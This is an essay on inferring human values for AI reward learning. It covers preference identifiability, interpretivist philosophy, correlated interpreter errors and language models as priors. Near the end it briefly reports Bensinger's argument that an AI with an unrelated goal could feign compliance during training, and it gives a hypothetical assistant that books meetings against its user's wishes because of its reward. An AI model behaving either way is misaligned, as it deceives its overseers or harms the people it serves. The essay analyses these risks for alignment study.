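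Armstrong grants his critics that people do well to trust their gut when they judge other people in ordinary situations. But he expects empathy to fail with strange minds, such as AI systems or humans who have altered themselves at will. His idea of an ordinary situation is broad enough to include the universe of *Star Trek*, whose aliens are slight variations on modern humans. He considers people in seventh-century China less typical.

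A reader of Armstrong's argument raised a different objection, comparing a person's values to the files on a computer. A physicist could simulate every particle of the machine without mentioning files, and the same style of proof would show that computers have none. The comparison is good, but it supports Armstrong as much as the reader. The reader concedes that finding files takes some definition, such as whatever appears in the file viewer. The similar definition the reader proposes for values is a normative assumption, namely that what people actually do serves their values better than most of what they could have done.

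### Labels on the parts of a mind

Perhaps an observer who could look inside a person would need no such assumption. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's policy, which is what it does in every circumstance. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, including its parts and how they connect. Labeled white-box knowledge also covers what the parts mean, with labels such as "beliefs," "preferences," and "action selector."

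A preference for simplicity is a great help in choosing among the many algorithms that produce the same policy, but it does not help in labeling an algorithm's parts. In Armstrong's diagram, observations feed into both beliefs and preferences, and both feed into the action selector. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves every arrow in place. An observer could also shrink those two parts to wires and count the rest of the agent as the action selector. This labeling is almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than the sensible one because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between parts.

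To exclude such labelings, the observer needs a richer idea of what a preference is. Armstrong suggests, for instance, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany a personal crisis. He leaves open how many such assumptions are needed. A few might be enough for an algorithm to find the rest, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be so entangled that even many examples would not separate them.

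The philosopher David Chalmers draws a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An interpreter can work from behavior, from all the physical facts, or, with an AI system, from the computation the system performs. To infer beliefs and desires from a computation, the interpreter also needs a theory of what gives internal states their content, and Chalmers says that no complete theory exists. One classic principle is that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. By this principle, the smoker who wishes to quit has a desire to smoke, since the smoker knows what lighting a cigarette does.

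There is also a more basic objection, that preferences may not be a part of the person at all. A reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined an agent with parameters a, b, c and d, and a function f such that

preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

where only the onlookers ever compute f. A complete map of the agent would then contain nothing to label "preferences." Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might still prove to be a natural category once someone had defined them well. Another reader offered the example of a hockey game. When the teams switch sides for the second period, a description that keeps the players' goals apart from their tactics copes with the change much more easily. Armstrong answered that this division may be simple only for someone who already has a human understanding of minds, and that the question needs empirical work.

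### Correct because it is the best interpretation

Several philosophers, known as interpretivists, accept that attributing beliefs and desires is an interpreter's work but deny that this makes the result arbitrary. Thorpe (2017) explains in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error* that, for Donald Davidson, a speaker has a belief if and only if a fully informed radical interpreter would conclude that the speaker has it. A radical interpreter starts with no knowledge of what the speaker means or believes.

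In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts settle these other facts, not offering a practical method. His answer is a list of principles taken from the common-sense understanding of people. One is charity, under which Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. Another is rationalization, under which Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) calls the interpretation that best satisfies the whole list "ipso facto correct."

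This suggests a reply to the impossibility result. Lewis holds that the principles implicitly define words such as "desire." On this view, we can rule out the decomposition in which the smoker wants illness and pursues it incompetently, because a state that broke the principles so thoroughly would not count as a desire. The normative assumption remains as part of the word's meaning.

It is easier to rule out absurd attributions by definition than to settle disputed ones. For the smoker who wishes to quit, the principle of rationalization favors attributing a desire for the cigarette, while the principle of charity favors attributing a desire for health. Lewis accepts that sometimes no interpretation fits every principle, and that different compromises then give different answers. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires.

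Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) proposes a test based on prediction. Taking the "intentional stance" toward something means treating it as a rational agent, working out the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicting that it will act on them. For Dennett, really believing something is just a matter of the belief appearing in the most predictive interpretation. He considers a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that and chose the desire to fit.

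The same reasoning rules out the greedy decomposition, in which people want exactly what they do, because it predicts nothing until someone supplies the behavior. The sign-reversed decomposition is harder to rule out because it predicts every act as well as the original does. Dennett can exclude it only by instructing interpreters to treat people as rational and to attribute to them the desires they ought to have, so this exclusion also depends on an assumption.

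Under interpretivism, the correct attribution is the one that best satisfies the principles given all the facts, so most interpreters can agree on a worse one if they know few of the facts. Lewis adds that they can also go wrong by considering only the individual. A hardware state in a defective pocket calculator still counts as storing a particular number, because that is what the state does in other calculators of that model. Similarly, Karl could want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would leave it out.

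### Charity and systematic error

Davidson thought charity is unavoidable, because an interpreter cannot begin without assuming that a speaker is right about most things. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past, and a companion with good eyesight and a clear view admires "that handsome yawl." The companion more likely learned the word differently than failed to see where the mast stands, so the interpreter removes the apparent error by giving "yawl" a different meaning.

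A charitable interpreter can also explain away a mistake by attributing a desire. Suppose a person regularly moves a mug too close to a laptop. One close pass could be a slip. After twenty in good light, a charitable interpreter has reason to conclude that the person wants the mug there, because otherwise the person keeps failing at something easy. A crude principle of charity therefore makes the same error as Boltzmann rationality, which is to treat a systematic mistake as a preference.

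Both philosophers allow for explicable errors. Lewis's improved version requires that Karl and his interpreters could share a method of learning from evidence and a set of basic values, and that their different histories explain most of the remaining differences. If the person with the mug learned to steer by watching a screen that exaggerated distances, the interpreter can attribute a misjudgment without being uncharitable. This allowance works less well for errors that the interpreters would make themselves. A bystander who would also have raised a bid after seeing a high number has no reason to think the buyer's bid needs explaining. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many cognitive biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary interpreters had been missing them.

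Critics of Davidson made a similar point about beliefs. Barry Stroud objected that successful interpretation guarantees only that interpreter and speaker agree, and both could be wrong. For example, two brains in vats, wired together to share a hallucination of sunshine, would each find the other's beliefs about it reasonable. Readers usually take Davidson to have answered that an omniscient interpreter, whose beliefs are all true, would also find speakers mostly right. But one could equally imagine an interpreter who is wrong about everything. Using the same method, this interpreter would also find that speakers mostly share the interpreter's beliefs, so the speakers would be mostly wrong.

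Thorpe argues that the objection misrepresents Davidson's position. It assumes what Thorpe calls agreement interpretivism, which requires only that interpreter and speaker agree. Davidson held truth interpretivism, which requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs that are mostly true. On that view, the brains in vats are not applying the method correctly, even if they agree with one another.

This may rescue Davidson's account of belief, but it is hard to extend to desire. When a speaker utters a certain sentence whenever a cat appears, the cat's presence is a fact that doesn't depend on the interpreter. Davidson wanted interpreters to find a person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good," but no one can check whether a religious fast is good the way they can check whether a cat is there. Truth interpretivism about desires would need a standard of what is worth wanting that does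 not depend on the interpreters. Lewis does without one. He imagines the objection that charity relies on mere opinion and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a sensible policy for an interpreter, but it doesn't correct errors about value that interpreters share.

### A fact that everyone could miss

Dennett contrasts his position with a stronger realism, on which having a belief is like having a virus. It is an objective fact about what is inside the person, and outsiders can only make educated guesses about it. If desires are like this too, there is a fact about whether the smoker wants to quit, and every interpreter could be wrong about it, perhaps including the smoker. Agreement among interpreters is then only evidence, and its strength depends on how reliable they are and whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

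Identifying a desire is harder than the comparison with a virus suggests, because the dispute is partly about which internal state should count as the desire. A laboratory doesn't have to decide what would count as a virus in each patient before it can identify one. Dennett says there is no fact about exactly what people believe and desire when they deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things. A strong realist has to say that there is such a fact, but so far can't say how to find it.

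### Several interpretations that are equally good

In 1960, W. V. O. Quine raised the possibility of ties between interpretations with the example of a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. A rabbit runs past and a local says "gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit," but the word could also apply to a stage in the life of a rabbit. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as the last one doesn't settle the matter, because the words translated as "is the same as" could mean "is a stage of the same animal as." A change in one part of the dictionary compensates for a change in another, much as a change in the planner compensates for a change in the reward function. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, with no fact to make one of them right.

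Darmstadter notes in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* that if someone sincerely assents to a sentence that equally good manuals translate in incompatible ways, it is unclear what that person believes.

On this view, agreement among interpreters mainly shows that they have the same habits. Quine explains that the alternatives are hard to see because linguists share unspoken rules, such as giving the shortest words to the most conspicuous objects, and because each known language comes with one established translation manual. Nobody builds a second one from scratch to show that it would work.

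Lewis did not believe that two different interpretations could both satisfy all his principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that he had overlooked a principle. Dennett thought two interpretations could be about equally good, but that this possibility was practically negligible for creatures as complex as people. That seems right for the commuter who ran for the bus, but it is less convincing for the smoker, whose case still allows two ordinary interpretations.

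If interpretations tie, Lewis suggests counting as Karl's attitudes only what they have in common. A machine that followed the same rule would neither restock the smoker's cigarettes nor throw them away on its own initiative, but it could still help the smoker get to work on time.

### How much a hundred agreeing judgments are worth

Whether agreement is good evidence also depends on how it arises, and some statistics make this precise. Suppose there is a correct answer t to the question of how strongly the smoker wants to quit, on a scale from 0 to 100. Interpreter number i gives the judgment

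x_i = t + b + e_i

where b is a bias that all interpreters share and e_i is an error that varies from case to case. Each e_i has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. They might be correlated because everyone saw the same misleading smile.

The sum of n judgments contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

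As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) of the average, assuming that each interpreter's typical error is 20 points and that there is no shared bias.

| Interpreters | Typical error, independent (ρ = 0) | Typical error, correlated (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 14.8 |
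| 100 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 14.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand interpreters are no better than two independent ones. Averaging also doesn't reduce the shared bias b, which is the same in every judgment. If everyone overestimates the wish to quit by 15 points, the average of a thousand judgments is also 15 points too high, on top of its other errors.

The interpreters can't detect the error they share by comparing judgments, because their judgments differ only by the error they don't share, which has variance σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the judgments spread around their own average by about 14 points. Treating a hundred of them as independent would give the average a typical error of about 1.4 points, when the true figure is ten times larger even without a shared bias. The average can also be less accurate when the interpreters agree more closely. If ρ rises to 0.9, the spread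 shrinks to 6 points, while the typical error of the average grows to 19.

ρ is a correlation between interpreters' errors, so measuring it requires cases with a known answer. Two excellent interpreters also give highly correlated judgments, because both are right. The 0.97 correlation between GPT-4o's and people's rankings in the candy experiment therefore can't show whether they share insights or mistakes.

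The calculation also assumes that t exists. For an interpretivist, t would be the verdict of a fully informed interpreter, and the arithmetic stays the same. But if two interpretations are tied, there is no t for the average to approximate, and the average describes only the interpreters.

### Confident agreement that later collapsed

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in the American South, published *Report on the Diseases and Physical Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, which attributed the flight of enslaved people to a mental illness he named drapetomania. He claimed that proper treatment could almost entirely prevent them from running away. In the terms used here, Cartwright attributed the escape to the planner, because in his view a disorder caused the running and the person had no real wish to be free. Southern periodicals reprinted the paper. In the North, Frederick Law Olmsted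 joked in *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856) that the disease must have come from Europe, since white indentured servants had often run away too.

The second case involved a whole profession. In 1952, the American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in its first diagnostic manual. In *Homosexuality: A Psychoanalytic Study* (1962), Irving Bieber and colleagues argued that homosexual men had underlying heterosexual desires but were too afraid to act on them. Like Cartwright, they classified people's behavior and stated desires as a malfunction. The association removed the diagnosis in 1973.

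The psychiatrists' errors were correlated because they had similar training and the homosexual men they studied were mostly patients. In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), the psychologist Evelyn Hooker removed both influences. She gave personality tests to 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men who were not in therapy, and had experts judge the results without knowing which men were homosexual. The experts could not tell the groups apart and rated them as equally well adjusted. Hooker measured adjustment rather than desires, but her result still bears on the psychiatrists' claim about what homosexual men really wanted, because that claim rested on the belief that these men were ill.

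A realist will say that the doctors missed a fact. An interpretivist can say that they interpreted badly, since Lewis's principle of charity would have required Cartwright to ask what he himself would want if someone owned him. A tie between the two interpretations is hard to take seriously here, because it would mean that drapetomania was as good an interpretation as the wish to be free.

People now also agree on the verdicts that replaced each of these, so the cases don't show that later agreement is always better. But the later verdicts don't rest on agreement alone. They take into account what the people concerned said about themselves, which the doctors had treated as a symptom or ignored. In the second case, the later verdict also fits the results of judges who did not know what they were expected to find.

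### A model trained on human interpretations

Suppose a language model has learned from human interpretations and reproduces exactly the average judgment of everyone who wrote about people like the smoker. With the figures above, its typical error is 14 points plus the shared bias. That is better than any one person's 20 points, so the model could be a useful adviser. But adding it to a panel of a hundred people would leave the panel's error almost unchanged, because the panel already shares the model's errors.

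Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose people agree that the smoker wants to quit, and the model produces the same verdict. If training has made it repeat the common human verdict 95 percent of the time, whether or not that verdict is correct, its agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by 0.95/0.95, which is 1. A witness who agreed with people 95 percent of the time when they were right and 30 percent of the time when they were wrong would more than triple the odds. Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Consulting several models trained on much the same text has the same flaw to a lesser degree.

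The dependence can be just as strong in a small system. Armstrong describes programmers who build a detector for clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on without really wanting to read the article. They collect the examples and adjust the system until its classifications look right to them. They rely on their own sense of what readers really want at each step, so if the detector then agrees with them, they have learned that the training worked.

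Real language models are less dependent than this on the common verdict, because their training text also includes people's later reports about their own choices and minority views that turned out to be right. If a model were trained on American writing up to 1851, its training text would include Cartwright's work and the autobiography that Frederick Douglass published in 1845, which explains why he ran away. But learning to predict both texts would not teach the model which author was right.

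## Whether pretraining supplies the missing assumption or moves it

A model that has learned to predict both Cartwright and Douglass will still give some answer when a developer asks why a person ran away. The answer depends on what else was in the training text, which model the developer picked and how the developer put the question. This suggests an objection to getting normative assumptions from pretrained models, which we can call the relocation argument:

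1. Reward inference needs an assumption that behavior cannot supply.
2. A pretrained model supplies one, which it has learned from its corpus.
3. Nothing in prediction training checks that assumption against what anyone really values.
4. The unverified choice has therefore moved to the selection of the corpus, the model and the prompt.

Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to what people wrote, so if writers usually explain an act wrongly, the model is trained to reproduce the wrong explanation. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The paper treats such output as evidence that the model has learned its corpus faithfully, which is correct if the model is judged by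 how well it predicts the text.

Training a model to predict text tests some of its beliefs about what people want. A model that took every smoker to be happy with smoking would give too little probability to stories in which smokers buy nicotine patches, and training would correct this. But this works only when two accounts of a person predict different text. When two decompositions lead to the same behavior, only what writers say about that behavior can distinguish them, and training teaches the model to reproduce whatever the writers say.

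*The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* (Rivelli, 2025) contains the closest published version of the argument, applied to machines that learn ethics from data. A system trained to predict text learns facts about which words follow which, even from a book about what people ought to do. Developers who train it on books from one ethical school have chosen that school, and if they use books from many schools, the text gives the system no basis for preferring one, so someone must still choose. Rivelli counts almost any human involvement as confirming the principle, so it is hard to imagine a system that would refute it. The relocation argument needs only the narrower claim that training does not check the choice.

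### The model as a description language

Armstrong and Mindermann note an exception to their simplicity theorem, which arises because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable decomposition of a person, while every other decomposition takes an enormous program. In that language, a preference for simplicity would pick the right answer. Translating between languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, where a few basic operations, such as reversing the signs of both planner and reward function, add at most a small constant c to the length of any decomposition.

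A pretrained model can serve as a language of the designed kind. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, any probability distribution defines a code in which an item with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) treats language models in this way. The length of a decomposition is then

L(p, R) = −log₂ P(p, R)

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes learning as a search for a description language that gives short codes to the data. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. When the data are human writing, the explanations people often give get short codes.

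Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 1/4 to the reading that a smoker wants health but has a weakness for nicotine, and one in a million to the reading that the smoker wants illness and pursues it incompetently. The lengths are then 2 bits and about 20 bits. Reversing the two signs adds about 18 bits, so for any c below that, this language is not reasonable in the technical sense and the proof does not cover it. Armstrong and Mindermann do not state this result, but it can be inferred from their theorem, and it shows how a pretrained model can fall outside the theorem without contradicting it.

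The short code has a cost, which appears in an inequality from *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If K is the length of the shortest program in an ordinary language, then, up to a small constant,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P)

One way to describe x is to describe the model P and then give the model's code for x. Suppose the reasonable decomposition of a person takes a million bits in an ordinary language and 2 bits in the model's code. Describing the model must then take at least 999,998 bits, give or take the constant. Those bits came from the corpus and the training program. If a developer counts them, the degenerate decompositions are again at least as simple as the reasonable one.

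This picture is simplified, because a language model assigns probabilities to sentences, not to planners and reward functions. Somebody therefore has to write a sentence for each decomposition. An unusual word can lengthen the code for an ordinary motive, so the wording is also part of the description language.

### Two corpora and one father

A father spanks his son every time the boy misbehaves. He might want an obedient son and spank him deliberately to that end, or he might want his son's trust and lose his temper every time. Both explanations predict the same spankings. We could train one model on a hypothetical corpus of old advice books for parents and another on a hypothetical corpus of recent parenting forums.

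| Decomposition | Old corpus: probability | Old corpus: length | Recent corpus: probability | Recent corpus: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants obedience, acts as intended | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Wants trust, loses his temper | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The remaining probability goes to other readings. An assistant using the first model starts with odds of 8 to 1 that the spanking is not a mistake, while one using the second starts with odds of 8 to 1 that it is a mistake. As with the nightly cake, seeing more spankings doesn't change either assistant's odds. The first assistant might remind the father to be consistent, and the second might suggest that he take a walk before speaking to the boy. Each model could still predict its own corpus very well.

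One model trained on such a corpus is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete sentences adapted from old opinion polls. One completion was that spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse." Another was that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. These completions are about conduct in general, not what a particular father wanted. But the one about spanking presents it as an effective way to prevent worse behavior, which fits the first reading of the father much better than the second.

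Yakura and colleagues warn that such answers do not establish what people of the period believed, because the written record is partial and unevenly preserved. This also matters for the relocation argument, because a corpus can be a poor guide both to what people value and to what they thought they valued.

The prompt also has a large influence. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), shifting the perspective of a scenario changed 21 to 27 percent of the moral verdicts from four models. Cues that pushed toward or against blaming the narrator changed 9 to 12 percent. But a prompt can't easily override what a model learned from its corpus. Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that telling a modern model to answer as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove later knowledge. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), a small model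 trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a far more capable modern one, although style is easier to measure than judgment.

The choice of model matters even when the prompt is the same. Shapira and colleagues found large differences between base and post-trained versions, and reward models differ depending on the model family they start from.

### What people write about what they do

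A corpus contains people's comments on behavior as well as the behavior itself. People make excuses ("I was exhausted"), apologize, warn friends against doing the same and blame relatives who do. Each of these connects an act to a claim about whether it served what the person wanted, so the impossibility result does not apply directly to a model trained on text.

Those judgments are useful only if they are evidence of what people value, and somebody has to assume that they are. Suppose the odds are 8 to 1 against the father having lost his temper, and then he says he is sorry. If fathers who lost their temper apologize 90 percent of the time, and fathers who believe in spanking do so 30 percent of the time to keep the peace at home, his apology triples the odds that he lost his temper, to 8 to 3 against. If apologizing is good manners in his circle, and both kinds of father do it 90 percent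 of the time, the same apology leaves the odds at 8 to 1 against.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give this a general form. They treat an utterance as a choice from a set of things the speaker could have said, and assume that the speaker chooses approximately well:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

Here c is the utterance, r is the speaker's reward function, and ψ(c) is what a robot would do if it followed the utterance. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but it should not, because someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The inference therefore depends on what else the person might have said. For example, a father's apology is more informative if he could easily have kept quiet than if his wife is standing beside him, waiting for it.

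The formula again assumes Boltzmann rationality, this time for speech. Jeon and colleagues propose it as a way to get more information from people, and it works well for that. But it also shows that a statement is evidence about a reward function only if we assume a planner that maps reward functions to what people say.

Interpreting a statement also requires an assumption about what the speaker believed. A neighbor who praises the father's patience may not know about the spankings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this problem for people who evaluate AI systems they cannot fully follow. Lang and Forré model what the evaluators believe the system did in order to infer the evaluators' values from their feedback. They also work out what ambiguity remains and when it disappears.

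So a rule such as "what writers imply about people's wants is usually true" is itself a normative assumption, like the one Armstrong makes about expressions of regret. A reader of Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* made this point years before anyone proposed using language models for this purpose. The reader objected that learning how people infer one another's preferences is no easier than learning the preferences, because the two are equally unidentifiable. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but thought neither task was hopeless, because neuroscience can study people's internal judgments of better and worse.

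Still, a normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward function it produces. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* shows this with a program that scans an agent's code for one part that assigns numbers to histories and another that chooses actions by consulting the first. If it finds them, it returns the first part as the reward function. The program can be short even if the reward function is enormous. On a human brain, it would find neither part and return a reward of zero, but a longer program with some knowledge of how people work might do better.

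"Trust what writers imply" could be a short rule of this sort, with the corpus supplying the detail. This is the best argument that pretraining does supply something, because no engineer could write down how much an irrelevant number affects a bid for chocolate, or which apologies are only politeness, and a large corpus contains a great deal about both. But the advice books and the parenting forums satisfy the rule equally well, so the verdict on the father depends on which of them the developer uses.

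### Priors that data cannot correct

One reply is that all inference needs priors, so reward inference is in no special trouble. Two commuters might disagree about whether a bus is late on 80 percent of days or only 20 percent. The first puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favor of 80 percent, and the second puts them at 9 to 1 in favor of 20 percent. If the bus is late on eight of the next ten days, each commuter's odds in favor of 80 percent are multiplied by 4⁶, or 4,096. The first commuter's odds are then about 37,000 to 1 and the second's about 455 to 1, so both are confident that the bus is late on 80 percent of days, and their initial disagreement hardly matters.

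This works because the two hypotheses predict different numbers of late buses. Statisticians have also studied what happens when hypotheses predict the same data. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, discusses data that contain only the whole-number part of each measurement. If people give their ages in completed years and the average is 40, the exact average lies between 40 and 41. Asking more people makes the ends of this range more certain but does not show where in the range the answer lies. With enough data, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to that range. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the general rule that, for any dataset, once we fix the part of the answer that the data can determine, the data do not change the probabilities for the rest. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified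 Models based on Support Function* (2012) contrasts this with the ordinary case, where the prior's influence often fades as data accumulate.

In reward inference, behavior determines the policy but not how to decompose that policy into a reward and a planner. Decompositions that produce the same policy predict the same behavior, so observing more of the father's behavior doesn't change the odds the model assigned to them.

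A defender of the reply could add that evidence can't correct some factual assumptions either. Any evidence that the future will resemble the past already assumes that it will, yet nobody gives up science for that reason. So being impossible to verify can't be the whole objection. But people seriously disagree about spanking, fasting and smoking, while they don't seriously disagree about whether the future will resemble the past, and no developer has to choose between a corpus that assumes it will and one that doesn't.

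### A broad record or a single formula

A second reply is that if engineers must assume something, a broad record of human judgment seems a better basis than the Boltzmann formula, which was chosen largely for convenience. That formula gets the reluctant smoker wrong every time, while a pretraining corpus includes millions of people's accounts of relapse, regret and relief.

This is right as a comparison, and it is the main reason to take pretrained models seriously here. A language model's common sense already helps robots, such as the one built by Hwang and colleagues, work out which features an instruction refers to. There is also evidence that the record leaves a broad imprint. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside seven base models for signs of five moral concerns and found all five in every model. Post-training strengthened or weakened this structure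 but did not create it. But the threshold for success was low, at 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and the test measured only agreement with human labels.

Broad data is also a limited safeguard. *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, describes a case where eighteen things matter but only seventeen of them vary between the good and bad examples in the data. A learner can then miss the eighteenth without making an error on that data. A commenter there replied that the complexity of human values is mostly a reason to collect more data. That seems correct for values that people argue about in print, but more data doesn't help with a value that nearly all writers take for granted, or with people who rarely write.

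A broad record also contains disagreements, and any way of settling them adds an assumption. Rivelli mentions Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments from crowdworkers. It was accurate on its benchmark but tended to fail in culturally unfamiliar cases, such as conflicts between individual autonomy and communal norms. Taking the majority view among the crowdworkers would be one way to settle such a conflict, but someone would have to choose that rule.

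### Assumptions that people can question

A third reply is that a pretrained model at least lets people challenge its assumptions. A user can ask why it labels the spanking a mistake, point out what the answer leaves out and ask again. Developers can make this easier. Sapora and colleagues' system writes reward functions as code that a person can check, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) is about expressing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language so that people can edit them. Rivelli wants developers to document and justify the ethical priors they build in, for public accountability.

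This is an advantage over an assumption that nobody has noticed, but a smaller one over the Boltzmann formula, which any critic can read in a minute. A language model's assumptions are spread over billions of weights, so a critic has to find them by questioning the model one case at a time, and rewording a question may change the answer.

It is harder to decide how to treat an objection once someone has made it. If the father protests that he was perfectly calm, the system can believe him or attribute the protest to embarrassment at having lost his temper. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a person's own assessment does not by itself settle such questions, because it changes with the person's history and with how someone presents the issue. Giving the father the last word about his own wants would be a defensible policy, and drapetomania is a good argument for it. But the policy is also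 a normative assumption, and people would have to adopt it deliberately, because a corpus full of other people's opinions about fathers does not favor it.

### What moving the assumption achieves

Moving the assumption into a corpus has some advantages. It makes absurd readings improbable without anyone listing them, so an assistant is unlikely to conclude that the smoker wants illness. It also covers far more situations than an engineer could anticipate. And it turns an abstract question about planners and reward functions into practical decisions about which books to include, which model to use and what to ask it, which a developer can write down and other people can dispute.

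It leaves open whether the resulting verdicts are right when people disagree. A developer may prefer the recent corpus to the advice books because training on it produces a verdict on the father that seems wiser, and the developer may well be correct. But then the developer's own opinion of spanking is the normative assumption, and the pretrained model only applies it to more fathers.

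## Knowing human values and having a correct reward prior

A model trained on recent parenting forums would know a great deal about what parents value, but sensible answers from it don't show that it has a correct reward prior. Reporting what people value is different from correctly attributing values to particular people based on what they do, and both are different from acting on those values. Reward inference depends on attribution, but evidence that a model knows human values usually concerns reporting, and the worry about powerful AI systems mostly concerns action.

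### Reporting, attribution and action

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an accountant stays at the office until nine most evenings. A language model's estimate that 80 percent of people would rather spend their evenings at home matches a good survey, so the model has described people's values accurately.

The model then has to estimate whether this accountant would rather be at home. If it answers 80 percent again, it doesn't account for late workers not being a random sample. Suppose that one in ten people who prefer being at home work late anyway, because they can't say no to their boss, and that six in ten people who prefer work stay late. Out of 100 people, 80 prefer home and 8 of them work late, while 20 prefer work and 12 of them work late. The probability that the accountant wants to go home is therefore 40 percent, half the model's estimate. A survey of late workers alone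 would give a better figure, but only if we assume that their answers reveal what they want.

A system can also attribute the right preference to someone and still fail to act on it. Suppose a calendar assistant correctly infers that the accountant wants to be home by six. If its developer rewarded it for the number of meetings it arranges, it may still book a meeting at seven that evening.

An assistant also doesn't need to infer a person's preferences correctly to behave well. If it never books evening meetings because of a company rule, it does what the accountant wants without inferring anything about her.

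### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger more optimistic about AI. All three were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. Barnett thought they had overestimated how hard it is to specify human values for a machine.

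Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother farther from the center of a burning building and does so by throwing her out of it. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what people mean and judges which outcomes are good about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could ask a later model that also handles images whether an outcome is good, and use its answers as a "human value function" when training another system.

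Barnett thought it mattered that people can see the answers. A machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or not report them, and then nobody could use its understanding. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the whole problem of aligning AI had become easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part is getting values into an AI's preferences, not just its predictive model. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but they aren't the reason nobody has built one. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to end up in the AI's preferences.

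Bensinger argued that preferences are harder to get right than beliefs because false beliefs make an AI's predictions fail, while caring less about human welfare need not make it worse at astrophysics. Another participant objected that developers can penalize bad conduct in training just as they penalize bad predictions. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal would behave as its trainers wished, and so avoid the penalty, if it believed that doing so would serve that goal.

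Soares estimated that choosing a target is less than a fifth of the problem, and thought GPT-4 had not solved the hard part of choosing one. The hard part is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimizes for them, which he said ordinary people can't do directly either. It is much easier to know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. He expected a superintelligence pointed at a language model's representation of human judgment to do worse than one pointed at a careful human, because small flaws in how the model represents people's reflection would compound.

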